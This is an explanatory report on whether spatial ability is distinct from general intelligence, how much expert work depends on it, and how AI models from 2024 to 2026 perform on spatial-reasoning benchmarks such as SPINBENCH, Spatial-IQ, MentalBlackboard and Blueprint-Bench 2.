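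In 2017 Rimfeld, Shakeshaft and colleagues, in *Spatial ability or spatial abilities*, reported results for 1,367 pairs aged 19 to 21. The twins took ten online tests, presented as a game:

- two kinds of maze
- drawing in two dimensions and in three
- assembling patterns from pieces
- mechanical reasoning
- paper folding
- mental rotation
- perspective-taking
- picturing the cross-section of a solid

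A single factor accounted for 42% of the variance in the ten scores. When the researchers tried two factors and allowed them to correlate, the two were almost perfectly correlated, so the second added nothing.

This single spatial factor captured something beyond *g*, since a model with both fitted better than a model with *g* alone. The composite spatial score was 69% heritable, and the same genetic influences affected all ten tests. To estimate how much of this heritability was specific to spatial ability, Rimfeld and colleagues first removed the genetic influences shared with a vocabulary test and with Raven's matrices, a test of completing visual patterns. This left 43% of the heritability. When they instead removed the influences shared with a broader measure of *g*, averaged from tests taken between the ages of 7 and 16, 59% was left.

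Surprisingly, controlling for the broader measure of *g* left more of the genetic variation in spatial ability unexplained than controlling for Raven's matrices alone. This is probably because Raven's matrices consist of figures and require some spatial skill, so controlling for them alone also removes some spatial ability. In the broader measure, vocabulary and general knowledge dilute their influence. Either way, a large part of the genetic variation in spatial ability does not overlap with *g*, but the share depends heavily on how researchers measure *g*.

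Those ten tests did not cover navigation. *Evidence for a unitary structure of spatial cognition beyond general intelligence* (Malanchini, Rimfeld and colleagues, 2020) tested it with a game in which players solve a mystery in a virtual city. The game's six tests included reading a map, remembering a route, following compass directions and heading for landmarks. The players were 2,660 twins aged 19 to 22, and 1,978 of them had also taken the earlier ten tests.

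This time, one factor did not fit the data well enough. Malanchini and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify a model in advance and check how well it reproduces the correlations between tests. On a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and values above 0.90 are acceptable, a single factor for all 16 tests scored 0.89 and three factors scored 0.95. The researchers called the three object manipulation, navigation and visualization, though the visualization factor consisted of scanning a scene and perspective-taking, and did not include paper folding.

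The three factors correlated between 0.73 and 0.95, so Malanchini and colleagues put a general spatial factor above them. This general factor accounted for 69% of the variance in object manipulation, 79% in navigation and all of it in visualization. It was 84% heritable, and 45% of that genetic variance was independent of *g*, so about 38% of the differences between people on this factor were both genetic and independent of *g*.

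These results are less clear than the title suggests. A model with one factor for each battery fitted as well as the three-factor model (0.96), but Malanchini and colleagues worried that it reflected the two games' different formats rather than different abilities. The two studies are also not independent, because they drew on the same group of twins and shared a battery. High heritability doesn't mean that spatial ability is fixed. Rimfeld and colleagues note that training raises scores by about half a standard deviation on average, enough to move someone from the median to about the 69th percentile.

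### Rotation and perspective-taking

Other researchers have found that spatial ability divides into parts. Hegarty and Waller (2004), in *A dissociation between mental rotation and perspective-taking spatial abilities*, followed up earlier evidence that mental rotation and perspective-taking are different abilities. In two experiments, they again found that the two were separate, whichever method they used to measure perspective-taking. They also found that the abilities were quite highly correlated.

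Differences in study design explain much of the apparent conflict with the twin studies. Finding a factor takes several tests of the same ability. In the worked example, an analyst with only one spatial test would see a verbal factor and one odd test weakly correlated with the rest. The ten-test battery included just one test of mental rotation and one of perspective-taking, and its designers had deliberately removed tests that were too similar, so it could hardly have revealed separate factors for the two abilities. When Malanchini and colleagues added a second perspective-taking test, the two perspective-taking tests grouped together, apart from mental rotation, roughly as Hegarty and Waller would predict.

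Still, more tests don't always reveal more abilities. In *Rotation is visualisation, 3D is 2D* (2016), Shakeshaft, Rimfeld and colleagues designed a test to separate mental rotation from visualization and two-dimensional items from three-dimensional ones. They gave it to 1,265 pairs of twins, and the results supported neither distinction.

### Evidence from the brain

Factor analysis can only show that people's scores cluster, but evidence from the brain could show whether different mechanisms produce the clusters. If one kind of injury harms spatial ability but spares language, and another does the reverse, the two abilities must depend at least partly on different parts of the brain.

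Brain damage can impair spatial ability while largely sparing language, or the reverse. People with damage to the back of the right hemisphere may speak fluently but be unable to copy a simple drawing. Some people who lose most of their language after a left-hemisphere stroke can still solve visual puzzles.

Williams syndrome, which results from a missing stretch of chromosome 7, is the best-known example of an uneven profile of abilities from birth. Most people with the condition have a mild or moderate intellectual disability, but their vocabulary and memory for faces are much better than their ability to draw or to copy a pattern with blocks. Many adults with Williams syndrome copy block patterns no better than young children do.

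Williams syndrome is weaker evidence for a separate spatial faculty than it first appears. Language in people with the condition is strong mainly in comparison with their spatial skill, and is usually still below average for their age. Their spatial difficulty is also uneven, since they recognise objects much better than they reconstruct arrangements of them. The missing genes affect the brain from the start of its development, so the adult brain is not a typical one with a spatial part removed. The syndrome shows that language can develop well beyond spatial skill, but not that either could develop normally without the other.

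Navigation and mental rotation rely on partly different brain regions. Malanchini and colleagues cite studies linking rotation mainly to the parietal lobes, near the top and back of the head, and learning the layout of large spaces to the hippocampus and the areas around it. But they report that damage to the structures involved in navigation typically causes broad memory problems, not only spatial ones. *Shared and Distinct Neural Bases of Large- and Small-Scale Spatial Ability* combined many brain-imaging studies and found that tasks with objects and tasks in large environments activate some of the same regions and some different ones. Correlations between test scores show a broadly similar partial overlap.

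### Is it just reasoning?

The psychologist David Lohman argued that tests of visualization may be hard to distinguish from tests of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Colom, Contreras and colleagues (2002) agree in *Vehicles of spatial ability* that the general spatial factor overlaps substantially with fluid reasoning. Fluid reasoning in turn is close to *g*. According to *More than just 1 g*, a large study of many test batteries found that fluid reasoning had the strongest loading on *g* of any broad ability, with no significant variance left over. If visualization tests mostly measure fluid reasoning, and fluid reasoning is mostly *g*, a "spatial" factor built from those tests may reflect little specifically spatial ability.

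The paper-folding item described earlier shows why this is plausible. Someone who chooses the wrong answer may have pictured the sheet correctly but forgotten one of the folds. Any hard reasoning problem requires keeping several steps in order.

But the objection is stronger against some tests than others. Rotating a simple figure quickly takes few steps, so it has less in common with fluid reasoning. Twin results also count against the strongest version of the objection. Rimfeld and colleagues removed whatever spatial ability shared with Raven's matrices, which are among the best tests of fluid reasoning, and 43% of its heritability remained. Since the matrices are partly spatial, that procedure may have removed too much. Visualization tests therefore seem to measure a mixture of spatial ability and fluid reasoning, and a high score on them is probably weaker evidence of specifically spatial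 skill than a high score on a speeded rotation test.

### Do the broad abilities add anything?

Some critics, notably Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom, accept that the broad abilities in CHC theory exist but doubt that they add much once *g* is known. Critics also complain that the theory makes few testable predictions and is too closely tied to a single commercial test.

The worked example shows how a factor can be real but add little beyond *g*. If the verbal and spatial factors correlate 0.5, *g* accounts for 41% of the variance in people's total scores on the three spatial tests, and spatial ability apart from *g* accounts for another 41%. The rest is error and the peculiarities of the tests. If the factors correlate 0.8, a two-factor model still fits better than a one-factor model, but *g* accounts for 65% of the variance and spatial ability apart from *g* for only 16%. A psychologist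 who read a low total as a spatial weakness would then often be wrong, because most low scorers would have a low *g*.

This is a serious problem for interpreting one child's profile on an IQ test, which typically includes only two or three spatial tests. It matters less for whether spatial ability is distinct, since the twin studies used 10 and 16 spatial tests and found a substantial part of spatial ability that *g* did not explain. Researchers can also test the critics' claim by checking whether spatial scores predict anything that other scores miss, such as the careers people go into.

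### Factors are not necessarily things

Even a factor model that fits perfectly doesn't prove that the mind contains a component for each factor. By 1914, Godfrey Thomson had realised that correlations between tests do not require Spearman's *g*. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived his alternative in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. In this model, the mind consists of a very large number of small elements called bonds, and two tests correlate because they draw on some of the same bonds.

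A version of Thomson's model reproduces the worked example exactly. Suppose there are two large pools of bonds of equal size, and that people's strength in one bond is unrelated to their strength in any other. Each verbal test draws at random on 71% of the first pool and 19% of the second. Each spatial test does the reverse. The correlation between two tests is then the number of bonds they share divided by the number each uses:

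- Two verbal tests, or two spatial tests: (0.71² + 0.19²) ÷ (0.71 + 0.19) = 0.6
- One of each: (2 × 0.71 × 0.19) ÷ (0.71 + 0.19) = 0.3

The correlations are the same as before, but nothing in this mind corresponds to *g*. Only about one bond in 400 contributes to all six tests. This mind also has no single spatial faculty, only a pool of bonds that spatial tests use more than verbal tests do.

More recently, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities begin separately and strengthen each other as a child develops, which would also produce positive correlations among all of them. These accounts are hard to tell apart using test scores taken at one time. Genetic results aren't enough to decide between them either, because a genetic influence on many small elements would look much like a genetic influence on one large ability.

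### What this means for a machine

All of these methods study differences between people, so an ability that hardly varies between people produces no factor. For example, nearly every adult can walk around a table and still know where the door is. Almost everyone would get full marks on a test of this ability, so the scores would vary too little to correlate with other tests, and a factor analyst would discard it. Rimfeld and colleagues discarded tests that were too easy or too hard for the general population. A machine without this ability would lack something basic that is not on any list of factors.

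The studies also include almost nobody without spatial ability. Even a twin in the bottom 5% on the rotation test could presumably pack a bag and find the way home. So the results can't show how well a mind with excellent language and reasoning but almost no spatial ability would cope, and a definition of AGI may have to classify such a system.

The correlations between spatial and other abilities may not hold for AI models. Among people, a large vocabulary is modest evidence of good spatial ability, perhaps because of shared genes, schooling or health. Those causes don't apply to AI models, and twin studies can't show whether models' abilities cluster in the same way. A test of AGI that left out spatial items because they correlate with everything else would rely on a pattern observed only in people.

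The human evidence is a good reason to test spatial ability directly, but it can't show that intelligence requires it. Tests of language and reasoning capture only part of spatial ability, so a definition of AGI as matching the range of human abilities could reasonably list it separately. If AGI is instead defined by the work it can do, the case for including spatial ability depends on how much of that work requires it.

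## How much does expert work depend on spatial ability?

Spatial ability predicts who becomes a scientist or engineer better than it predicts how well they work once they know their field. Experienced geologists, chemists and surgeons often solve problems that look spatial by using their knowledge of the field, and make little use of the skills that spatial tests measure. Designing something new may be different, though the evidence is thin. A system with weak spatial reasoning could therefore do much expert work, including some that involves maps and shapes, but probably not the work of an architect.

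### Careers

Project TALENT, the 1960 study of American high school students that Major and colleagues used to compare models of intelligence, is also one of the best sources of data on careers. Researchers tested about 400,000 students over a week and contacted them again one, five and eleven years after graduation. *Three Crucial Dimensions for Students With Intellectual Gifts* (Lubinski and Kell, 2018) describes how Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2009) compared the students' test scores with the degrees they later earned.

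Students who later took degrees in engineering, physical science, or mathematics and computer science, from bachelor's degrees to doctorates, had on average scored higher on spatial tests than on verbal ones. In the six other fields, which ranged from education to biology, verbal scores were higher, except among people with bachelor's degrees in business. The future scientists and engineers also tended to have more general ability, but that doesn't fully explain the result. Uttal, Miller and Newcombe (2013) report in *Exploring and Enhancing Spatial Thinking* that spatial scores still predicted who entered careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics after controlling for verbal and mathematical skills.

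*Measuring Spatial Ability for Talent Identification, Educational Assessment, and Support* (Budakova, Likhanov and colleagues, 2021) reports that 45% of the people who earned STEM doctorates had scored in the top 4% on spatial ability 11 years earlier, and nearly 90% had scored in the top 23%. Many of them would also have had high mathematical scores, and these percentages don't separate the two abilities. About one in ten of the doctorates went to people from the lower 77%, so high spatial ability was a big advantage but not a strict requirement.

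The "spatial" score in this research measured more than spatial ability. Uttal, Miller and Newcombe reproduce items from its four tests, which involved folding a flat piece of metal into an object, rotating a flat figure, understanding mechanical diagrams, and finding the rule that completes a pattern of figures. The pattern test closely resembles Raven's matrices, a test of fluid reasoning. Wai and colleagues controlled for verbal and mathematical ability but not for fluid reasoning, so some of the predictive power they credit to spatial ability may come from general reasoning ability.

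Interest may also explain some of the link between spatial ability and careers such as engineering. Teenagers with strong spatial ability were more likely than most to enjoy working with their hands, according to Scientific American's *Recognizing Spatial Intelligence*, co-written by Lubinski and Benbow. Someone might choose engineering because they like machines, whether or not the job requires them to rotate shapes in their head.

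Spatial scores also help predict what very able people go on to produce. Kell, Lubinski and colleagues (2013), in *Creativity and Technical Innovation*, followed up 563 people who had taken spatial tests and scored in the top 0.5% on the SAT, a college entrance exam, at age 13. By their late forties, 65 had published in STEM, 35 in biology or medicine, and 27 in the arts, humanities, law or social sciences. Another 33 had patents but no publications. The mathematical and verbal parts of the SAT accounted for 10.8% of the variance among these outcomes and spatial ability for another 7.6%, leaving more than four-fifths unexplained.

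That comparison probably overstates the value of the spatial tests relative to the SAT. Everyone in the group had done extremely well on the SAT, so their scores on it varied less than those of ordinary teenagers, while their spatial scores varied widely. In a less selective group, the SAT would probably have explained more. The result is still informative about people who are all very good at mathematics and language. Lubinski and Kell note that those with patents had about the same spatial ability as those with STEM publications, but lower mathematical and verbal scores.

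Budakova and colleagues tested 1,470 Russian teenagers who had excelled in science, the arts or sport. The young scientists averaged 78 out of 123 on the ten-test battery from the British twin study, the arts group 56 and the sports group 39. The scientists also did best on Raven's matrices, so their lead isn't purely spatial. They averaged only 6.2 out of 15 on the perspective-taking test, which allowed 20 seconds per item, so a machine with a low raw score on a similar test may not be far behind talented people.

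### What happens once people know the field

Uttal and Cohen (2012), in *Spatial Thinking and STEM Education*, reviewed research on experts in several spatial fields and concluded that spatial ability matters less as people learn more about their field. They warn that few studies have looked at experts.

David Hambrick and colleagues took geologists and geology students to four areas in the mountains of Montana and asked them to map the underground rock structures from what they could see at the surface. The researchers scored each map against one made by two experts. The participants had taken tests of spatial ability and geological knowledge the day before. Among those who knew less geology, people with strong spatial ability did nearly as well as the more knowledgeable group, while people with weak spatial ability did much worse. Among those who knew more, spatial ability made no difference.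 Their spatial scores varied as much as the other group's, so uniformly high spatial ability doesn't explain this result.

*Beyond small-scale spatial skills* reports only 67 participants, so each half had about 33 people. In a group that size, researchers would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more often than not. "Weak" spatial ability here also means below the median for geologists and geology students, who can all read a map.

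The chemist Mike Stieff found a similar pattern in his own field. He showed novices and experts the block figures from Shepard and Metzler's experiment, along with diagrams of symmetric molecules. On the block figures, both groups took longer as the angle between the figures increased, as usual. On the molecules, the novices still slowed down, but the experts took about the same time at every angle. The experts apparently knew enough about the molecules to tell whether two were the same without rotating either, but their expertise didn't make them better at rotating unfamiliar shapes. *Situating space* reports similar findings for laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery.

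The evidence from dentistry is mixed. After a year of training, dental students had improved at picturing slices through a tooth but not through an unfamiliar egg-shaped object, so they seem to have learned about teeth rather than gained a general skill. But scores on general spatial tests still predicted how well students did on the tooth test, even in their fourth year. Those scores also modestly predicted marks in restorative dentistry, but not in anatomy.

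Board games suggest why some kinds of expertise depend on spatial ability more than others. Spatial ability doesn't consistently predict how well people play chess, even though the game looks very spatial. Chess experts sometimes classify two positions as "the same" when one has four pieces and the other nine, because they see the same plan of attack in both. Scrabble does depend on spatial ability, even among national champions. Uttal and Cohen point out that chess players study past matches and learn recurring patterns, whereas Scrabble players have to find places for their letters on a board that keeps changing.

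Experts may need spatial ability most when their knowledge runs out. Uttal and Cohen suggest that this happens when a scientist discovers a new kind of structure, as Watson and Crick did with DNA, and in engineering design and architecture, which regularly require new layouts. They call the suggestion speculative. If they are right, it matters for AI because experts would need spatial ability most in the jobs where familiar solutions are least useful.

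### Training

Uttal and Cohen explain the career statistics by arguing that beginners need spatial ability to get through difficult early courses, before they know enough to manage without it. In a study of more than 140,000 students at Ohio universities, over 40% of those who started a STEM major did not complete it. Uttal and Cohen acknowledge that this doesn't prove that poor spatial ability is a frequent cause.

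Training studies test the idea better, because researchers can raise people's spatial ability and see whether they then learn more. Uttal, Meadow and colleagues (2012), in *The Malleability of Spatial Skills*, combined more than 200 training studies and found an average gain of 0.47 standard deviations over control groups, close to the half a standard deviation that Rimfeld and colleagues mention. The gains extended to spatial tasks that the training hadn't covered and, in studies that checked later, lasted for up to four months.

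Control groups improved as well, often by more than 0.4 standard deviations, and much of this improvement probably came from taking the tests repeatedly. Anyone comparing a machine with a human baseline should therefore check whether the people had practised the tests.

Fewer studies have tested whether spatial training helps people learn science. In one randomised trial, 12 hours of training raised the physics grades of gifted undergraduates by a third of a letter grade. The benefit was still present after two and a half months but gone after eight to ten. Spatial ability may have become less important as the students learned more physics, or the training may have worn off. *Locating the potential development of spatial ability in the Swedish national curriculum* describes a later study of 3,948 first-year college students, in which training improved engineering problem-solving and more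 women stayed in engineering.

An AI system can learn chemistry from text without first passing a course that relies on mental rotation, so the career statistics may exaggerate how much weak spatial ability would hold it back.

### How employers' jobs rate

*Browse by Abilities*, from the US occupational database O*NET, lists two "Spatial Abilities" among its 21 cognitive abilities, which are separate from the physical, psychomotor and sensory ones. Spatial orientation is knowing where you are in your surroundings, or where other objects are in relation to you. Visualization is imagining how an object will look after it moves or its parts change position. This classification supports reading "cognitive tasks" in definitions of AGI as including spatial reasoning.

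The database also rates how important each ability is to each occupation, from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important). In an early release, treasurers and controllers, who manage organisations' finances, had the minimum rating of 1.00 for spatial orientation. Their rating for visualization was 2.63, close to the 2.75 for memorization but well below the 4.13 for inductive reasoning. Airline pilots have high ratings for spatial orientation, and architects have high ratings for visualization.

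Such ratings describe how people do a job, and a machine may do it differently. They may not even show which abilities experts rely on. Hambrick's results suggest that an experienced geologist may hardly use visualization to draw a bedrock map, though a rater watching the work could reasonably mark it as important.

### Experts without imagery or sight

Some experts in spatial fields have little or no visual imagery, even though it seems essential to spatial thinking. People with this condition, called aphantasia, can still solve mental rotation problems. The neurologist Adam Zeman and colleagues described a retired building surveyor, known as MX, who lost his imagery after a heart procedure. He could still do mental rotation tasks, but his response times did not rise with the angle of rotation in the usual way, so he was probably using a different method. Ed Catmull, a co-founder of Pixar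 who helped develop ways of modelling curved surfaces on computers, also says he can't form mental pictures.

Blind people can rotate objects by touch, as the studies of simulated letters found. In the 1960s Bernard Morin, a French mathematician who lost his sight at six, worked out a series of stages for turning a sphere inside out. The surface can pass through itself but must not tear or crease. The mathematician Charles Pugh later built wire models of the stages. Morin's six years of sight may have helped him, since people blind from early life did worse at picturing cross-sections.

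Catmull lacked mental imagery and Morin lacked sight, but both obviously had plenty of spatial ability, so their cases don't show that experts can do without it. A machine likewise wouldn't need humanlike mental pictures to do expert spatial work, but it would need some way to get the right answers.

A more relevant case would be a successful mechanical engineer who scored in the bottom 1% on spatial tests. The career studies don't show whether such people exist, because they report averages and broad bands of scores. The geology study doesn't either, because a geologist who couldn't picture landforms would probably have quit long before reaching the camp in Montana.

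### Tests of paid work

Tests that give AI systems real professional tasks avoid some of these problems, since they measure the finished work and not the abilities behind it. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, and experienced professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. It includes mechanical and industrial engineers but not architects or drafters, and most of its jobs, such as accounting, law and sales, involve little spatial reasoning. A model could therefore do badly on every engineering drawing and still have a high overall score.

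The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, includes far more spatial work than GDPval. It consists of 240 projects that paid freelancers had completed, including architectural plans, product designs, 3D models, animations and games. In autumn 2025, the best model matched or beat the professionals in nearly half of GDPval's comparisons, but the best AI agent completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects to an acceptable standard. Newer models score higher on both tests.

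Spatial reasoning can't fully explain that gap. The freelance projects generally took people longer, and many of the agents' failures were unfinished or corrupted files. Other failures looked spatial, such as a house whose appearance changed from one 3D view to the next. Each test's headline score combines all kinds of work into one rate, so a rise could come entirely from writing and data analysis. Separate scores for drafting and 3D design would be much better evidence about spatial work.

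### Jobs a spatially weak system could do

A system with expert knowledge and reasoning but much worse spatial ability than a typical adult could probably do most of the work of a treasurer, an editor or a lawyer. Uttal and Cohen report that in the career data Wai and colleagues analysed, strong spatial ability made people less likely to enter law or business. Some tasks in these jobs are spatial, such as interpreting a site plan in a boundary dispute, but the system could ask a surveyor for help, as a lawyer can.

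An AI system without ordinary spatial ability might manage many jobs in which the spatial problems are familiar. In radiology, for example, trainees tend to describe where something is on an X-ray image, whereas experts, who may have read hundreds of thousands of images, describe where it is in the patient's body and what disease could have caused it. An AI system can learn from even more cases. But human experts can also fall back on ordinary spatial ability when they see something strange. A system that can't might do well on average but fail on unusual cases, for which a hospital most needs an expert.

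Design is the hardest area for a system with weak spatial reasoning. Architects, mechanical engineers and chemists who devise new structures can't rely on recognising a past answer, nor can a surgeon planning an operation on unusual anatomy. Software could make up for some of the weakness, because a design program can calculate whether two parts collide and show an object from any side. The system would still have to come up with a layout worth checking, or try a very large number of them. Trying many layouts might work for a bracket with a few measurable requirements, but it seems much less promising for a hospital, where the architect must judge how hundreds of rooms, corridors and people will fit together.

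Weak spatial reasoning would also rule out some expert work outside the professions. Lubinski and Kell list master carpenters, electricians and plumbers among the people who depend on spatial talent. A system that couldn't plan a pipe's route through an existing building would be a poor adviser to a plumber, even if it knew every regulation.

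## How well do current AI models reason about space?

On most tests modelled on those psychologists give to people, AI models reason about space much worse than ordinary adults. But researchers ran most of these tests on models from 2025 and early 2026, and newer models have improved quickly on practical tasks. By November 2026, one model had tied a human baseline for drawing floor plans from photographs, and another had reportedly passed it. None of the studies shows how models compare with architects, engineers or other people whose work is spatial.

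### Early results

When Ramakrishnan and colleagues adapted psychologists' tests for AI in a benchmark called SPACE, the leading models of the time did little better than chance on mental rotation. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that on part of SPACE, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored 43.8%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 70.8%. People averaged 88.9%, so the gap between OpenAI's models and people shrank from 45 points to 18 in 15 months.

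The GPT-5 figure comes from internal tests at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. It is below the 80% pass mark for visual reasoning in *A Definition of AGI*, which Khoja co-wrote.

Models improved similarly on MindCube, a benchmark of memory for the layout of a space. GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%, still below the human average. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to keep closing both gaps without a new breakthrough.

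### Rotation and perspective-taking

Spatial-IQ, which Rim and colleagues published in July 2026, includes a form of mental rotation. The researchers generated pictures of identical objects, such as boxes or soup cans, stacked in a 4×4×4 grid. They showed two views of the same stack, 90 or 180 degrees apart, and asked how many objects were visible in the second view but not in the first. To answer, a person has to match the objects in one picture to those in the other. That is harder than judging whether two block figures have the same shape, and people did badly at it.

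Over 3,000 views, people typed the right number 46.4% of the time at 90 degrees and 45.8% at 180 degrees. At 90 degrees, the eight models ranged from 3.5% to 40.1%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Pro (37.8%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (35.1%). By these figures alone, the best models were only slightly worse than people.

People improve greatly, and far outscore the models, when both choose from five pictures, only one of which has the right objects coloured in. Rim and colleagues found that people then got 96.5% at 90 degrees and 97.1% at 180. Claude Opus 4.6, again the best model, got 41.7% and 40.2%, where guessing would give 20%. People probably gain so much because they can check each picture against the two views and reject it as soon as they see one wrongly coloured box. A mistake in the models' prompt may have held them back a little, since its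 introduction said the coloured pictures showed the second view when they showed the first.

Lucky guesses are also more likely on questions with typed numerical answers than one might expect. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open-weight model, got 25.7% of the typed 90-degree questions right, though it correctly counted the visible objects in a single picture only 0.2% of the time. The right answer is presumably often a small number, so a model could do fairly well by always giving the same one. If so, the 40.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 is less impressive than it looks.

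*SPINBENCH* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) tests rotation and perspective-taking with 2,739 questions about pictures of cars, faces, household products and objects on tables. In a typical question, an object spins 135 degrees clockwise, and the model chooses which of four pictures shows the result. People scored 91.2% overall, and GPT-5, the best of 43 models, scored 78.5%.

GPT-5's average combines some excellent results with some poor ones. Zhang and colleagues adjust for guessing with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

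| Task | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Judging which of two objects is closer to the viewer | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Rotating a car | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Rotating a household product | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Choosing how a scene looks from another side | 0.22 | 0.86 |

Most of the other models were near chance on mental rotation and perspective-taking.

Zhang and colleagues showed models and people two pictures of a person, before and after turning, and asked which way the person had turned. They asked this from the viewer's side and from the person's own side, where left and right are swapped. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 97% right from the viewer's side but only 17% from the person's own side. With two options, 17% is far below chance, so the model was evidently usually giving the viewer's answer to both questions. People had some trouble too, scoring about 63% from the viewer's side and 80% from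 the person's own.

*Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) uses simple drawings, closer to those in the classic paper tests. The benchmark has 800 multiple-choice questions, 100 for each of eight tasks. Three involve transforming shapes: mental rotation, paper folding and composing a solid from a flat pattern. The other five involve finding patterns, analogies and symmetries, so the total score measures more than spatial ability. Thirty non-expert adults aged 20 to 40 each answered 40 questions after eight practice examples.

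| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental rotation | 35.6% | 81.0% | 25% |
| Paper folding | 31.1% | 80.1% | 25% |
| Composing a solid | 51.8% | 82.0% | 25% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average of the 18 models, at 33% over all eight tasks, against about 80% for people. Sinha and colleagues also sorted the questions by difficulty. People's scores fell from more than 80% on the easy questions to 25% on the hardest, while the models' scores stayed between 20% and 45% at every level. The researchers conclude that people fail because a question is hard, but the models can't do the basic operation at all. That conclusion is reasonable given scores so close to chance, but it applies only to models from 2025 or earlier, the only ones tested.

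### Right totals, wrong parts

The main task in Spatial-IQ comes from an intelligence test for children. The test-taker looks at a picture of a stack of objects and gives the total number, including hidden objects that must be there to hold up others. People got 82.1% right. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 17.7%, and GPT-5.4 got 8.3%. People's accuracy fell from 95.5% on stacks of four to eight objects to 69.1% on stacks of 26 or more, while the models' combined accuracy fell from 31.5% to 1%.

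Rim and colleagues also asked simpler questions about each stack, including how many columns and layers it has, how many objects are visible, and how many visible objects rest directly on a hidden one. In 82% of the views, no hidden objects are on top of each other, so the last number equals the number of hidden objects, and adding it to the number of visible objects should give the total. The researchers asked every question separately, so they could check whether a model's answers were consistent.

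Suppose a stack has 11 visible boxes and three hidden ones, 14 in all. A person who miscounts the visible boxes might answer 10 visible, three hidden and 13 in all, which is wrong but consistent. A model might answer nine visible, two hidden and 14 in all. Its total is right, but it probably didn't get there by adding its two counts, which sum to 11. A test that recorded only totals would mark the model right and the person wrong.

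People's answers added up in this way for 69.1% of the stacks, compared with 64.2% for Qwen3.5-27B, 43.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 32.8% for GPT-5.4 and 18.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. Even when Gemini 3 Pro got both the visible and hidden counts right, its total was right 48% of the time, compared with 90.6% for people. A model could also pass this test by always answering that nothing is hidden and repeating its visible count as the total.

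Rim and colleagues then checked whether, when a model counted the visible objects correctly, it also knew the number of columns and layers. On average, people got each of these right 84.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 got them right 48.5% of the time. This doesn't prove that the model was guessing, because someone can count the visible boxes one by one without thinking about columns, and in an almost solid block it is quicker to count the gaps and subtract. The researchers describe their steps as a hypothesis about how people usually count and don't claim that every solver must follow them.

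Researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-32B on pictures of stacks labeled only with the correct total, and its accuracy on new stacks rose from 2.9% to 40.1%. But it then answered 88% of simpler questions about the stacks by repeating the total, and it never got the number of layers right. This may be partly because the training had taught it to produce only totals. When the researchers instead trained the model to work through the steps and then rewarded it for correct totals, its accuracy reached 62.6%.

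After the same training, a smaller model that had seen only computer-generated stacks improved from 4% to 38% on 50 photographs of real boxes. A large gap between models and people can therefore shrink quickly once developers train for the task.

These results show why the choice of test matters in a milestone definition. If only results matter, as Burnell and colleagues propose, a correct total is a success. But the number of layers in a stack is also a result that a system can get right or wrong. A model trained to pass a milestone based on totals alone might still be unable to describe the stack it had just counted.

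### Paper folding

*MentalBlackboard* (Yilmaz, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) is a considerably harder version of the paper-folding test. The sheet can have up to four folds, including diagonal ones, and in some items it rotates between folds. The holes have different shapes, such as stars and letters. The solver has to write down the size, shape, position and direction of every hole in the unfolded sheet, rather than choose from five patterns, and one mistake fails the item.

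OpenAI's o3 did best, solving 25% of the items when it got the folds as text, 10% as pictures and 8% as video. GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, solved only 3% of the text items. In a reversed version of the task, where the solver sees the unfolded sheet and has to plan the folds and punches that would produce it, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 10%.

People's score of 75% isn't comparable to o3's 25%, because people were given only the easier items, with one or two steps. On those items, Yilmaz and colleagues found that o3 scored 41% with text, 22% with pictures and 17% with video. The human score is also very uncertain, because workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, gave only 16 answers for each version of the test. A score of 75% therefore means 12 correct answers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 90%.

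The strict scoring explains part of the remaining gap. On videos with a single vertical fold, o3 put every hole in the right place, which is all the classic test measures, yet only 56% of its answers were completely right because it often got the direction of a hole wrong. But with a single diagonal fold, it put only about half of the holes in the right place and got no item completely right.

### Floor plans

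*Blueprint-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, is closer to work that people pay for. Each agent gets about 20 photographs of the inside of an apartment and has to draw a floor plan that shows the rooms, their relative sizes and the doorways between them. It works through 50 apartments in a row and can keep notes, so it can use what it learned from the early ones on the later ones.

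The score depends mainly on which rooms connect to which. Half of it is the number of connections that the agent's plan shares with the real plan, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a hall leads to a kitchen, a living room, a bedroom and a bathroom, and another doorway joins the kitchen to the living room. If the agent leaves out that doorway and adds a nonexistent one between the bedroom and the bathroom, the two plans share four connections out of six, a ratio of 0.67.

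The other half of the score covers the number of doors in each room (20%), how densely the rooms connect (10%), the number of rooms (10%), the number of doors (5%) and orientation (5%). Andon Labs then rescales the result so that random plans get 0 and a perfect plan gets 1. Models nearly always do well on the number of rooms, but only the good ones work out the connections.

On this scale, people scored 0.586. When the benchmark came out in May 2026, GPT-5.5 led the models with 0.362. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was the first to match the human score. Gemini 4 Argon (0.544), Claude Opus 5.5 (0.512) and GPT-6 Astra (0.497) scored lower. GPT-6.2 Astra reportedly passed the human score in November 2026. Andon Labs estimates that the best score has been rising by about 0.04 a month.

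The tie with people is less exact than it looks, because people did only 12 of the 50 apartments, and those may have been easier or harder than the rest. The shared score of 0.586 is also far from a perfect plan, so matching people on this test still means making many mistakes.

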